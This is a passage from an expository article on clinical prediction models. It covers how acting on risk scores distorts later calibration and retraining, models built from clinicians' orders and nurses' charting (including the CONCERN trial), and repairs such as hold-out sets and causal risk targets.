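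A calibration check would have revealed that something had changed at the cancer centre, because the model predicted 40 percent survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20 percent of them survived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that, in this setting, a model can stay calibrated after deployment only if it changed nobody's treatment or if the changes had no effect. We should therefore expect poor calibration from any model that alters outcomes, for better or worse. Resetting the prediction to 20 percent would be dangerous, because the model would then be correct and doctors would have a stronger reason to withhold radiotherapy.

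Balcarcel and colleagues describe the same problem for ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. In their hypothetical case, a model gives a stem-cell transplant patient with severe lung failure a 9 percent chance of survival, just below the hospital's 10 percent cut-off. The hospital stops giving ECMO to such patients, they die, and the retrained model puts their chance at zero. If ECMO later improved enough to save such patients, the hospital's records would not show it.

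### Retraining on altered records

If a risk score prompts successful treatment and developers retrain the model on the new outcomes without accounting for that treatment, the new model will underestimate risk. Liley and colleagues compare this to influenza vaccination. Widespread vaccination makes the risk of influenza look small, and someone who took the new figures at face value would conclude that people no longer need the vaccine.

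Suppose that certain patients have a 50 percent risk of an emergency admission if untreated and 10 percent if treated. The first model, trained before anyone acted on a score, correctly predicts 50 percent. If doctors treat a share of these patients equal to the latest score, the observed risk each time is

next score = 0.50 − 0.40 × current score

Successive models then predict 50, 30, 38 and 35 percent, and settle near 36 percent, which is neither the treated nor the untreated risk. If doctors instead treat all of these patients when the score is above 30 percent and none of them otherwise, the predictions alternate between 50 and 10 percent indefinitely, and all the patients go untreated whenever the model predicts 10 percent.

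Liley and colleagues proved that both patterns can occur when doctors' responses vary smoothly with the score. Their proof assumes that each new model uses only the latest data. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review, cites a study that found retraining on the full history more robust than updating on recent data alone. In the second example, averaging the first two rounds would give 30 percent. That is closer to the untreated risk than 10 percent is, but still far too low.

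### A simulation of retraining and of several models at once

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated these effects with the records of 130,000 patients from Mount Sinai in New York and the Boston hospital in MIMIC-IV. They assumed that staff acted on some of a model's correct warnings and prevented those deaths, so they changed those patients' labels from "died" to "survived".

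In the first scenario, the researchers divided the Boston data into ten periods. They ran a model trained on one period during the next, then retrained it using the changed labels. Each time, they set the threshold to catch 90 percent of deaths. When staff prevented only 5 percent of correctly predicted deaths, one round of retraining reduced the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.74. Specificity, the share of survivors whom the model does not flag, fell from 0.44 to 0.27. Performance levelled off after two or three rounds.

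Another assumption may explain part of this large loss from so few prevented deaths. To represent neglect, the simulation also relabeled as deaths 1 percent of the survivors whom the model had correctly rated low-risk. Catching 90 percent of deaths then requires a lower threshold that flags some of these patients, which produces many more false alarms. Vaid and colleagues write that retraining impairs the model even without neglect, but these figures include the effect of neglect.

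The second scenario tested whether using one model can degrade the data used to train another. A model that predicted acute kidney injury was in use at Mount Sinai before the researchers trained a model to predict death within five days. Of the 1,074 deaths in the second model's training data, 404 had followed a kidney injury within 72 hours. When staff prevented the injury in half of the correctly predicted cases, 185 of those deaths were no longer in the data. The second model's AUROC fell only from 0.86 to 0.83, but its specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.54. Using other models could therefore alter a hospital's data for training a model to predict death, even if the hospital had never used one for that purpose.

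In the third scenario, both models ran together, and acting on one prediction was assumed to make the patient's other predictions invalid. When staff acted on 75 percent of correct warnings, the share of all predictions that were both valid and correct fell from 0.45 to 0.33 for kidney injury and from 0.49 to 0.35 for death. These drops follow almost directly from the assumption, which made 25 percent of the kidney injury predictions and 30 percent of the death predictions invalid. In practice, giving fluids for a kidney problem may barely change a patient's risk of death, and a model that runs every 20 minutes soon replaces its old score.

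The final version appeared in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in October 2023. According to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), specificity fell by 9 to 39 percent in the first scenario and by 8 to 15 percent in the second, consistent with the earlier figures.

### When an alert raises the next score

When a model uses clinicians' orders as inputs, its alerts can also change its later scores. Suppose a sepsis model estimates a patient's risk at 10 percent, which is log odds of −2.2, and sets off an alert. A doctor who had no particular concern orders a lactate test, prompted by the alert. If the order adds 1.1 to the log odds, the next score is 25 percent, although the patient's condition has not changed. A colleague who sees the higher score may start antibiotics, which can raise it again.

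Orders prompted by alerts then enter the training data. If doctors' own suspicions led to 100 orders and 30 of those patients had sepsis, an order implied a 30 percent risk. If alerts add another 100 orders and 10 of those patients have sepsis, the figure drops to 20 percent. A retrained model will give too little weight to a worried doctor's order and too much to one prompted by an alert.

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues suggest that doctors' efforts to explain an unexpectedly high score could make the live data differ from the training data, but they did not measure how often this happens.

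### What hospitals have observed

Some evidence from real hospitals supports the first step of the loop. MetroHealth, for example, reported faster antibiotics with visible sepsis alerts. There is much less evidence for the later steps. In 2018, *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* noted that people had seen such loops in predictive policing but not yet in healthcare. Seven years later, Balcarcel and colleagues still used hypothetical patients to illustrate both kinds of loop. The evidence for the harmful prophecy and the swinging scores comes from proofs, and the evidence for the losses from retraining comes from simulations.

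van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that a successful deployment could partly explain poor results such as those of Epic's first sepsis model in 2021. This is possible, but that model flagged few septic patients before doctors had acted, so it had little opportunity to prevent cases. The steady share of patients with sepsis after the switch to Epic's revised model also counts against a strong loop, although cases that the alerts prevented could have offset cases that they added by prompting cultures and antibiotics.

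Poor record-keeping may partly explain the shortage of observations. If a hospital doesn't record who saw a score and what they did about it, researchers can't distinguish a prevented death from a false alarm.

### Safeguards and their costs

The simplest proposal is to record when staff saw a score and whether they acted on it. The University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* says the simulation's results show a need to track the people whom predictions affect. Vaid and colleagues accept that hospitals would have to stop using their models until they had a system for this. A log also can't show whether the doctor would have given the same treatment without seeing the score.

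It is also unclear how to use the log in retraining. When Vaid and colleagues gave the model an extra input showing that staff had acted on a prediction, the model relied too heavily on that input and did worse on later patients. Removing patients whose predictions staff acted on leaves fewer examples of an outcome that is already rare. Without accurate logs, developers might have to remove everyone the model had flagged.

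Another option is a hold-out set, a random group of patients for whom the hospital calculates no score. Developers train the next model on this group alone. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea to a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy. Aspirin lowers the risk but has slight risks of its own, so doctors give it mainly to women with high scores. If developers retrained on all the women, they would underestimate the danger for those whom aspirin had protected. They can't use only the women who had a score and no aspirin, because most of them had low scores.

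Women in the hold-out set lose the benefit of the score, so more of them will develop pre-eclampsia. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues respond that the alternatives eventually give everyone a less accurate score. They proved that, under certain assumptions, the total cost does not have to grow faster than N^(2/3) for a population of N. At that rate, a population a thousand times as large would have about 100 times the total cost and a tenth of the cost per patient. This favours national programmes over single hospitals. A small hold-out set would also contain few cases, about 20 in a set of 1,000 if the outcome affects 2 percent of patients.

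Doctors may also apply what they learned from the score to patients without a score. And a hold-out set shows risk under usual care, so it would not have corrected the asthma pattern in the pneumonia data.

Logs and hold-out sets don't directly measure whether the model helps patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster-randomised trial, which randomly assigns which doctors or wards see the scores and compares patients' outcomes. Comparing a hospital before and after it installs a model is weaker, because other things change at the same time. They also criticise American and European regulators' guidance for focusing on predictive performance, which can improve even when the model harms patients.

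Balcarcel and colleagues object that such trials can be expensive, complicated or unethical, and that their results may not apply to other hospitals. A trial can also take so long that the model is out of date by the end. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* adds that medical definitions may change during a trial, as they did for sepsis in 2016. That objection is weaker if the trial counts deaths, which don't depend on how doctors define sepsis. Hospitals that plan to introduce a model ward by ward could choose the order at random. Until the last ward began using the model, the wards still waiting would provide both a comparison group and a hold-out set.

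## Can a model that relies on clinicians' actions still be useful?

Clinicians' actions predict outcomes well, which is enough for some purposes. For example, a manager estimating how many beds will be free next week can use a forecast based on doctors' orders. A 2025 randomised trial reported fewer deaths on hospital units that used a score built from nurses' charting habits. Whether such a prediction helps depends on who receives it and how they use it.

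### How much the bill predicts

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues trained a model on first-day charges, without test results or vital signs. Its performance came close to that of a full-record model that Rajkomar and colleagues published in 2018. For deaths in hospital, the charges model had an AUROC of 0.89 and the full-record model 0.95. The full-record model had an average of 217,000 features per patient, while the charges model had 120 per admission, according to *Behind the paper*, a commentary by the charges team.

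The gap for deaths is larger than it looks. An AUROC of 0.89 means the model puts 11 of every 100 pairs of patients in the wrong order, and an AUROC of 0.95 means it does so for 5, so the full-record model made fewer than half as many ranking errors. The figures are 29 and 23 for readmission, and 18 and 14 for a long stay.

Much of the 0.89 also depends little on clinicians' judgement. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues trained simpler models, first on age, sex, race, marital status and insurance, then with added details such as the type of admission and the admitting doctor's specialty. They report that these models captured most of the signal in the full-record benchmark. An 85-year-old admitted as an emergency is more likely to die than a 30-year-old admitted for planned surgery, regardless of what the doctor suspects.

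The comparison can't show what the full-record model relied on. Its developers tuned it to each of its two hospitals, which may explain part of its lead. Its inputs included notes, diagnoses and orders as well as vital signs and test results, so it could have reached 0.95 mainly through clinicians' actions, mainly through physiology or through both. A direct test would be to retrain the model without the clinician-initiated data.

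Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues conclude that a model must beat the figures they report before it guides decisions about individual patients, which is too strict as a general rule. A model that used only vital signs might have an AUROC of 0.85 and still be right about the few patients whom doctors misjudge.

Their paper proposes a use for this kind of disagreement. Suppose a doctor reads a patient's lung scan and thinks a bright spot is in an airway, when it is a clot in an artery. A model based on the doctor's later orders would rate the patient as low-risk, while a model based on the scan itself might rate the patient as high-risk. When the two models disagree like this, either the doctor or the scan model has made a mistake, and the hospital should find out which.

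### The heart-attack experiment

The same team trained a second set of models only on heart-attack patients from 2013 to 2017, at hospitals with at least 100 such patients. They then tested both sets on heart-attack admissions from 2018. The specialised models predicted outcomes better than the general ones, although they were trained on less than 1 percent as many admissions.

One explanation is that the meaning of an action depends on the diagnosis. Suppose, as an invented example, that a hospital has 10,000 admissions, of which 200 are for heart attacks, and gives aspirin only to heart-attack patients:

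| Patients | Number | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack, aspirin | 180 | 9 | 5% |
| Heart attack, no aspirin | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| Other illness, no aspirin | 9,800 | 147 | 1.5% |

Across the whole hospital, patients who receive aspirin die about three times as often as those who don't. Among heart-attack patients, those who receive it die a quarter as often as those who don't, perhaps because doctors withhold aspirin from patients who are bleeding. A general model can learn both patterns only if patients' other hospital charges indicate who has had a heart attack.

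Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues take the result as evidence that these models depend on a doctor having made the diagnosis. This is plausible, but low blood pressure also means different things in different diseases, so a specialised model might do better with physiological inputs too. The study didn't test this. It also selected the heart-attack patients by payment group, which hospitals assign after discharge, so a hospital couldn't use it to choose a model on the first day. The researchers describe identifying such groups in advance as a key challenge.

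### A score built from nurses' charting

Agniel and colleagues showed that the timing of a test often predicts survival better than its result, and argued that researchers should model the process of care explicitly. On this view, a blood test at an odd hour is useful because it reflects a clinician's judgement that nobody wrote down. An early-warning system called CONCERN (Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs, or registered nurses) applies this idea.

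Most early-warning scores add up points for abnormal vital signs. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain* (Rossetti, Knaplund and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that instead counts how often nurses make entries, regardless of the values. It counts 15 kinds of entry over the past 12 hours, including pulse and temperature readings, comments attached to them, as-needed drugs given and scheduled drugs withheld. It counts each kind separately for common and uncommon times of day. It also looks for 21 topics in nursing notes, such as chest pain or general concern.

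Some of these counts contain information that is missing from the values. For example, a nurse may keep turning up a patient's oxygen supply to hold the blood oxygen reading at a normal level. A score based on vital signs would register only the normal reading. Nurses told the researchers that they typically add a comment to the reading in this situation to alert the doctor, and the model counts the comment. Breathing rate is also informative because it is the only vital sign that staff measure by hand in patients who aren't on a ventilator.

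The system shows the result as green for low risk, yellow for increased risk or red for high risk, and updates the colour every hour. The trial protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2021), set the thresholds so that 2 to 3 percent of patients would be red and 20 to 25 percent yellow.

News coverage often says that CONCERN detects deterioration 42 hours earlier than other scores. The figure comes from a comparison of likelihood ratios. For a score x and a time h hours ahead,

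L(x, h) = P(x | event in h hours) / P(x | no event in h hours)

A red CONCERN score had about the same ratio for an event 48 hours later as high scores on two standard vital-sign scales had for an event 6 hours later. This 42-hour difference doesn't mean that CONCERN turned red 42 hours before the other scores rose in the same patient. A stricter threshold tends to give a higher ratio, so the comparison is fair only if the scores flag similar shares of patients.

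The choice of outcome also favoured CONCERN. An "event" meant death, cardiac arrest, sepsis, an unplanned transfer to intensive care or a call to the hospital's rapid-response team. Staff decide on the last two, often because a nurse is worried, so a score based on nurses' worry has an advantage in predicting them.

### The CONCERN trial

Rossetti and colleagues published the trial in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. It ran for a year at four hospitals in two health systems, in New York and Massachusetts. The team randomised hospital units instead of patients because doctors and nurses treat many patients and could have applied what they learned from one patient's score to another. Staff on the CONCERN units had a short training session and saw the coloured score in their patient list. The other units gave usual care without the score.

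The trial covered 74 units, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI tool captures all-cause deteriorations, lowers risk of death by 35%*. Patient Safety Solutions' *New Early Warning System Integrates Nurse Surveillance Patterns* (2025) gives the results for 33,024 hospital stays with CONCERN and 27,869 without:

| Outcome | Reported change with CONCERN | Adjusted ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 35.6% lower risk | 0.64 |
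| Length of stay | 11.2% shorter | 0.91 |
| Sepsis | 7.5% lower risk | 0.93 |
| Unplanned transfer to intensive care | 24.9% higher risk | 1.25 |

All four differences were statistically significant. The adjusted ratio for length of stay implies a 9 percent reduction, so the 11.2 percent figure presumably comes from unadjusted data. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* reports a reduction of more than half a day.

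The protocol's planning assumptions were 37.5 deaths per 10,000 patient-days and an average stay of 6 days, which works out to about 2.3 deaths per 100 admissions. At that rate, a 35.6 percent reduction would prevent about one death per 125 admissions.

*How AI Uses Nurses' Expertise to Detect Patient Deterioration Earlier in Hospitals* (Casey, 2025) reports a co-developer's claim that 12 percent more people left hospital alive. That can't be right if taken literally, because if 2.3 percent of patients die, preventing every death would increase the number of survivors by just 2.4 percent. The 12 percent figure may describe how quickly patients went home alive.

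The rise in transfers to intensive care is the hardest result to interpret. The protocol listed these transfers among the harms CONCERN was meant to reduce. The developers now regard the increase as a sign that staff responded sooner, which fits the lower death rate. But the added transfers use beds and staff. In a review of the trial for JournalFeed, Liu advises hospitals to increase their intensive-care capacity before they adopt the system. *Clinical decision support system using artificial intelligence*, Columbia Technology Ventures' listing for companies that might license the software, says the trial showed fewer unplanned transfers, the opposite of the reported result. The listing also shows that Columbia, the developers' university, has a commercial interest in the system.

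Randomising 74 units allows larger chance differences between the groups than randomising 60,000 patients would. For example, if the usual-care group included more intensive-care units, it would have had more deaths regardless of the score's effect. The protocol specified an analysis that allowed for different baselines in intensive care and elsewhere, which should remove most of any such effect. The trial also excluded patients in hospice or palliative care and, according to Casey, those on transplant and cancer units.

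A more basic limit is that the trial tested several things at once. Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features*, note that training, the way the hospitals introduced the system and the display design may all have contributed to its success. No group of units received the same training and display with a score based on vital signs instead, so the trial can't show how much of the benefit came from using nurses' behaviour.

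Follow-up studies of the trial add little evidence that the score helps patients. Columbia University's *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)* summarises one that looked at 1,013 stays with an unplanned transfer to intensive care and found fewer deaths among patients from CONCERN units. That could happen even if the score helped nobody. Suppose that 20 of 100 transferred patients die under usual care, and that the score leads staff to transfer another 25 patients with milder illness, 1 of whom dies with or without the transfer. The death rate among transferred patients falls from 20 to 17 percent, although the same people die. The lower death rate across all patients in the trial is much stronger evidence.

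### Passing a nurse's concern to a doctor

Both CONCERN and Epic's first sepsis model relied on what clinicians did, but the sepsis model rarely gave a warning before doctors had begun to act. A score s is useful to a reader who already has knowledge K only if

P(Y | K, s) ≠ P(Y | K)

where Y is the outcome. When a doctor has just ordered antibiotics for suspected sepsis, K includes that suspicion, and a sepsis alert based on the order hardly changes the doctor's estimate. CONCERN takes its information from nurses and shows it to the whole team. Rossetti and colleagues write that the nurse already knows the patient is at risk, and that the purpose of the system is to make this visible to the others.

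Suppose that nurses on a ward watch 50 of 1,000 patients unusually closely. Ten of the 50 deteriorate, as do 10 of the other 950. A doctor who doesn't know which patients worry the nurses would put everyone's risk at 2 percent. A score that identified the 50 would raise the doctor's estimate for them to 20 percent and lower it to about 1 percent for the rest. The nurses' estimates would stay the same. If they had already phoned the doctor about 40 of the 50, the score could help only with the remaining 10.

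Nurses' concerns often don't reach doctors. Rossetti and colleagues report that other staff rarely look at the comments nurses attach to vital signs. Wan and colleagues cite research in which nurses struggled to justify a worry when the patient's vital signs were still normal. *When Nurses Worry*, a 2025 analysis of nurses' intuition, reports that patients can get help late because nurses don't speak up.

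The two systems also use information from different stages of care. An antibiotic order is already part of sepsis treatment, so an alert that follows it leaves the doctor with less to do. Extra checks usually come before anyone has decided on treatment, when a warning can still change what happens.

This explanation is plausible, but the trial doesn't prove it. The score may have made nurses more confident about calling a doctor, or combined small concerns held by different people. In UCSF CODEX's *Q&A with Kelly Gleason, PhD, RN, FAAN, on the CONCERN study*, Gleason, a nurse researcher, points out that extra charting can begin with a nurse, a care assistant, a medical student or a worried relative.

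Nurses' behaviour also adds information to vital signs. Wan and colleagues used records of 63,285 intensive-care patients, of whom 5.4 percent died or had a cardiac arrest. They compared a standard vital-sign score, a model that used only the number of entries of each kind, and a model that used both:

| Inputs | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vital-sign score | 0.67 | 24% | 12% |
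| Number of entries | 0.67 | 23% | 19% |
| Both | 0.71 | 28% | 26% |

The combined model gave about three false alarms for every true one, compared with seven for the vital-sign score. The two sources seem to identify partly different patients, so a model of clinicians' behaviour can be worth adding even when it is no more accurate than the score already in use. However, the study made each prediction 12 hours before the event or discharge, and counting back from the outcome tends to make prediction look easier than it is on a ward. The study also used a simpler model than the trial did.

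### Which uses tolerate these signals?

| Use | Can the model rely on clinicians' actions? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Planning beds and staff | Yes | The manager needs an accurate total, and doesn't need to learn anything new about each patient |
| Forecasting bills | Yes | The hospital charges for the actions themselves |
| Adjusting comparisons in research | Usually | Earlier orders reflect how ill patients seemed before treatment |
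| Spreading concern within a team | Yes, if the reader doesn't already share the concern | The score carries one person's knowledge to another |
| Detecting an illness first | No | Before anyone suspects the illness, nobody has acted on it |
| Deciding who can go without care | No | A low risk may be the result of that care, or of nobody having checked |

To plan beds and staff, a manager can add up the predicted probabilities to estimate how many patients will have a long stay. In Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues' data, about 21 percent of patients stayed at least a week, so a hospital with 400 similar new admissions should expect about 83 long stays. Errors about individual patients partly cancel out in the total, but an error that affects everyone does not. If a new policy adds routine tests and the average prediction rises to 30 percent, the forecast becomes 120, although the patients are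 no sicker. But the manager will find out within a couple of weeks and can correct the model without any patient having been harmed.

Using the scores to set staffing could create a feedback loop if the model counts nurses' entries. Extra nurses have time for more checks, which raise the scores and make the added staffing seem justified.

A troponin order predicts a higher bill partly because the test is on the bill, so the order doesn't need to reflect the patient's illness correctly, as it would in a medical prediction. Relying on orders becomes a problem if an insurer pays the hospital according to the forecast, because the hospital could then increase its income by ordering more tests.

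Researchers who compare two treatments need to allow for doctors giving them to different kinds of patients. Rusanov and colleagues found that sicker patients have much fuller records, so the amount of earlier testing can stand in for severity. Suppose that a drug has no effect on survival. Of 500 heavily tested patients, 20 percent die and 400 receive the drug. Of 500 lightly tested patients, 5 percent die and 100 receive it. Of the 500 patients who took the drug, 85 die (17 percent), compared with 40 of the 500 who didn't (8 percent). The drug appears to double the death rate, but the difference disappears when the researchers compare patients with the same level of testing.

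When researchers adjust for the number of tests to estimate a treatment's effect, they should count only tests from before the treatment began. If a drug harms patients' kidneys, their doctors will order more kidney tests afterwards, and adjusting for those tests would hide part of the harm.

CONCERN depends on nurses entering data promptly. Gleason notes that charting varies between hospitals, between units and even between nurses on the same unit, and that nurses may enter vital signs later when a shift gets busy. A patient who is getting worse on a short-staffed night could have a green score because the nurse hasn't had time to chart. Nurses might also start charting more to raise a score. Gleason thinks this could make the system more effective by giving nurses a way to show their worry, but the developers would then have to retrain the model.

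**First detection.** Messages between staff are often missing when a hospital most needs a warning. *Development and Validation of a Machine Learning Algorithm Using Clinical Pages* (2023) predicted deterioration within three hours from the text of pages, the short messages that staff send one another about patients. Its AUROC was 0.87, against 0.78 for a standard early-warning score. But when *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration* (2026) examined 5,114 deteriorations, staff had sent no page about the patient in the previous 24 hours in 12.6 percent of cases, and no new page in the last 6 hours in 53.8 percent. Staff may have spoken in person about some of these patients. An independent warning would be most useful for the others, but a model that reads pages would have had no recent pages to use.

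Withholding care because of a low predicted risk can be dangerous. As the asthma pattern in the pneumonia data shows, the risk may stay low only while patients keep getting the treatment that produced it. With charting scores, if nurses checked green patients less often, the resulting drop in entries would also help keep those scores green even as the patients got worse. A hospital can reasonably use a red score to prompt a visit, but it shouldn't skip a check because a patient's score is green.

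## What repairs are available, and what does each cost?

A hospital needs a model that depends less on past care if it wants to detect an illness before its doctors do or decide who can safely go without care. Developers can change the model's inputs, its training data or the risk it predicts, or adjust the model once it is in use. With any of these repairs, they still need time limits that exclude information recorded after the time of prediction.

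| Repair | Problem it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out orders and treatments | Repeating clinicians' suspicion | Lost information, and results still show who had a test |
| Train on data from before the first order | Repeating clinicians' suspicion | Fewer cases and less data for each |
| Predict risk under a stated treatment | Treatment paradox | Needs a record of whatever guided the treatment |
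| Learn severity from comparisons | Treatment paradox | The score is not a probability |
| Ignore unstable causal links | Changes in practice | Lower accuracy where practice stays the same |
| Recalibrate | Predicted risks that are too high or too low | The ranking of patients stays as it was |

### Leaving out orders and treatments

The simplest repair is to restrict the inputs to vital signs, test results and demographic details, which may reduce accuracy only slightly. Kamran and colleagues built a sepsis model that didn't use orders as inputs. Its AUROC was 0.02 lower than that of Epic's first model for predictions made before patients met the sepsis criteria, and 0.04 higher for predictions made before the first order. But because theirs was a separate model, the comparison doesn't measure how much accuracy Epic's model would lose without its order inputs. Their model also used nurses'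 assessment scores, which contain some clinical judgement.

Test results still show which tests were ordered, because a lactate value exists only if someone ordered the test. Filling in missing results with a normal value doesn't hide this. Suppose 800 patients have no lactate test, 16 of them develop sepsis, and the developer enters a normal value of 1.0 for all 800. Another 20 patients have a real result of 1.0, and 20 have a result of 1.1. Three patients in each of these two groups develop sepsis, a higher rate than among the untested patients because doctors test the patients who worry them. In the training data, a lactate of 1.0 then carries a risk of 2.3 percent (19 of 820) and a lactate of 1.1 a risk of 15 percent. Tested patients have the same risk at both values, so the jump comes from mixing untested patients into the 1.0 group rather than from biology.

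A stricter version uses only measurements that staff take from every patient, and keeps one reading from each four-hour period to hide extra checks. This discards the additional readings from patients who are getting worse, which may be the most useful. Lasko and colleagues expect local practice to affect nearly everything in a health record, so they think removing every unstable pattern could ruin a model's accuracy.

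Restricting inputs also does nothing about the treatment paradox. If patients with low blood pressure get fluids at once and recover, a model that uses only vital signs will still underestimate how dangerous low blood pressure is without fluids.

### Training on the period before recognition

Developers can also cut off each patient's training data at the first relevant order, so the model never learns from what happens after doctors act. Kamran and colleagues warn that training on later data may lead a model to rely on clinical suspicion, but they did not retrain Epic's model to measure the difference.

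The cut-off can leave few cases to learn from. At Michigan, 85 percent of septic stays had an order before the patient met the criteria, so excluding those stays would leave only 573 cases. Using the early data from those stays keeps many of the cases, but not all. If the model predicts sepsis within six hours and a patient's antibiotic order came 11 hours before the criteria were met, every prediction time before the order is too early to count as a case. The model then learns to treat that patient's early signs as harmless. A quarter of the antibiotic orders for septic patients came at least that early.

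A longer horizon would keep these patients but make the warning less specific. Developers could instead count the first order as an outcome alongside sepsis, but many patients with an order never develop sepsis, so the model would partly be predicting what doctors do.

The result also depends on which clinical order is used to mark when clinicians recognized sepsis, as Kamran and colleagues found with Epic's model. Any such rule also has to apply to patients without sepsis, or the length of the record will reveal the label, as it did at Duke.

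### Choosing which risk to predict

Neither of these repairs tells a doctor what would happen to a patient without treatment. van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction meets causal inference*, show how much the answer depends on which risk a model targets. They used records of 2,045 Dutch patients who started dialysis between 1997 and 2007, of whom 749 later received a kidney transplant. For a 50-year-old on haemodialysis, they estimated these ten-year risks:

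| Risk | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Death, with transplants allocated as usual | 43% |
| Death before any transplant | 34% |
| Death or a transplant, whichever comes first | 95% |
| Death if there were no transplants | 59–62% |

Only the last figure is useful for deciding whether to transplant. A doctor who mistook the 43 percent for the risk without a transplant would understate that risk by 16 to 19 percentage points. The first three figures also become wrong if hospitals change how they allocate transplants.

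The risk under a stated treatment a is

P(Y^a = 1 | x)

where x is what the model knows about the patient and Y^a is the outcome that would follow if the patient received a, whatever treatment they actually had. Let A be the treatment that patients in the records received. Developers can estimate this risk from those records under three conditions:

- **No unmeasured confounding.** Among patients with the same x, knowing A gives no further information about Y^a.
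- **Consistency.** A patient who received a had the outcome Y^a. This requires "intensive care", for example, to mean roughly the same thing throughout the data.
- **Positivity.** P(A = a | x) > 0, so that some patients of every kind received a. To compare treating with not treating, the data must include treated and untreated patients of every kind.

It follows that

P(Y^a = 1 | x) = P(Y^a = 1 | x, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | x, A = a)

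The first equality follows from the absence of confounding, and the second follows from consistency. Positivity ensures that there are patients with data to estimate the last term.

### How severity breaks the estimate

Doctors give more treatment to sicker patients, and a record rarely contains everything that made a patient look sick. Suppose that 1,000 patients have the same x, but half are mildly ill and half severely ill. A treatment halves the risk of death in both groups:

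| | Treated | Deaths if treated | Deaths if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 mild cases | 50 | 2% | 4% |
| 500 severe cases | 450 | 20% | 40% |

Among the 500 treated patients, 91 die (18 percent). Among the 500 untreated patients, 38 die (8 percent). A model without data on severity would estimate that the treatment more than doubles the risk of death. It would also estimate the risk without treatment at 8 percent, although 22 percent of all 1,000 patients would die if nobody treated them.

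If the training data record the severity, l, developers can correct the estimate:

P(Y^a = 1 | x) = Σₗ P(Y = 1 | x, l, A = a) P(l | x)

In this example, the formula gives (0.5 × 4) + (0.5 × 40) = 22 percent for no treatment. The finished model needs only x as input, not l. But if doctors had treated every severe case, the records would contain no untreated severe patients, and no formula could recover the 40 percent. The asthma problem is the same if hospitals sent every asthma patient with pneumonia to intensive care, which is why an expert has to edit the asthma term by hand.

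*The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) shows the confusion with a New Zealand model developed on more than 400,000 people. For a woman who smokes and has a systolic blood pressure of 120, the model gave an 11 percent risk of cardiovascular disease within five years if she took blood pressure drugs and 8 percent if she didn't. Stopping the drugs on that basis would be dangerous. People who take them have often had high blood pressure for years, and the model had no input for past high blood pressure. The reading of 120 may add to the problem, because the drugs could have lowered it.

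Training only on untreated people would give about the same 8 percent, because those people were healthier to begin with. Training only on treated people is also common. The 2024 paper cites a review of 58 studies of models for ECMO, the machine that adds oxygen to the blood. All 58 used only patients who had received ECMO, even though 11 were meant to help doctors decide whether to start it.

The dialysis figures have a similar weakness. The estimates without transplants adjusted for age, type of dialysis and at most three other measures: existing diseases, body mass index and blood calcium. If surgeons chose healthier patients in ways these measures didn't capture, the patients left on dialysis were sicker, and 59 to 62 percent is too high.

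Randomised trials remove confounding, but they are often small and exclude many kinds of patient. Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia (2021), in *Invited Commentary*, favour a compromise: take the treatment's effect from trials and use it to correct a model built on ordinary records. Suppose 7 percent of a group have a heart attack within ten years, half of the group start statins soon after the prediction, and trials show that statins cut the risk by a quarter. If r is the risk without statins, then 0.5r + 0.5(0.75r) = 7 percent, so r is 8 percent. The correction works only if the people who started statins would have had the same risk as the rest without them, and if the effect in the trials applies to them.

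Not every model needs this repair. Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, argue that it is an overstatement to call any non-causal prediction model potentially futile or harmful, since such models are meant to predict an outcome, not the effect of changing a risk factor. This is a fair defence of a model used to plan beds, but a weak one for a model used to decide who gets treated.

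### A model that can switch treatment off

Schulam and Saria (2017), in *Reliable Decision Support using Counterfactual Models*, built a model that estimates how each treatment changes a patient's measurements over time, then predicts the course with no further treatment. They compared it with an ordinary model of the same form that averaged over whatever treatments patients went on to receive. The patients were simulated, so the researchers knew who would have deteriorated without treatment. They trained both models under three treatment policies and tested them on the same patients:

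| Policy in the training data | AUROC, ordinary model | AUROC, counterfactual model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.853 | 0.872 |
| B | 0.832 | 0.872 |
| C, which violates the assumptions | 0.806 | 0.829 |

Switching the training data from policy A to policy B changed the ordinary model's risk scores by an average of 0.083 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the counterfactual model's by 0.001. The counterfactual model lost most of this stability under policy C, where its scores changed by 0.128.

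Hospital data probably resemble policy C more than the others. The method assumes that treatment decisions depend only on recorded information and that, given the patient's history, the timing of a measurement is unrelated to its value. A doctor who orders a blood test because a patient looks pale breaks the second assumption. Schulam and Saria note that nobody can test these assumptions statistically. They also applied the model to 428 intensive-care patients with kidney problems, but couldn't check its predictions of what would have happened under different dialysis.

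### Learning severity instead of outcomes

If prompt treatment prevents a death, the patient's record shows a survivor, however ill the patient was. Dyagilev and Saria (2015), in *Learning (Predictive) Risk Scores in the Presence of Censoring due to Interventions*, avoid using such outcomes as labels. They train a score, g, on pairs of patient states in which one is clearly worse than the other. Training penalises two things:

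- a pair in which the worse state does not score at least one point higher, by 1 − [g(worse) − g(better)]
- a sudden change between consecutive readings, by the square of (change in score / time elapsed)

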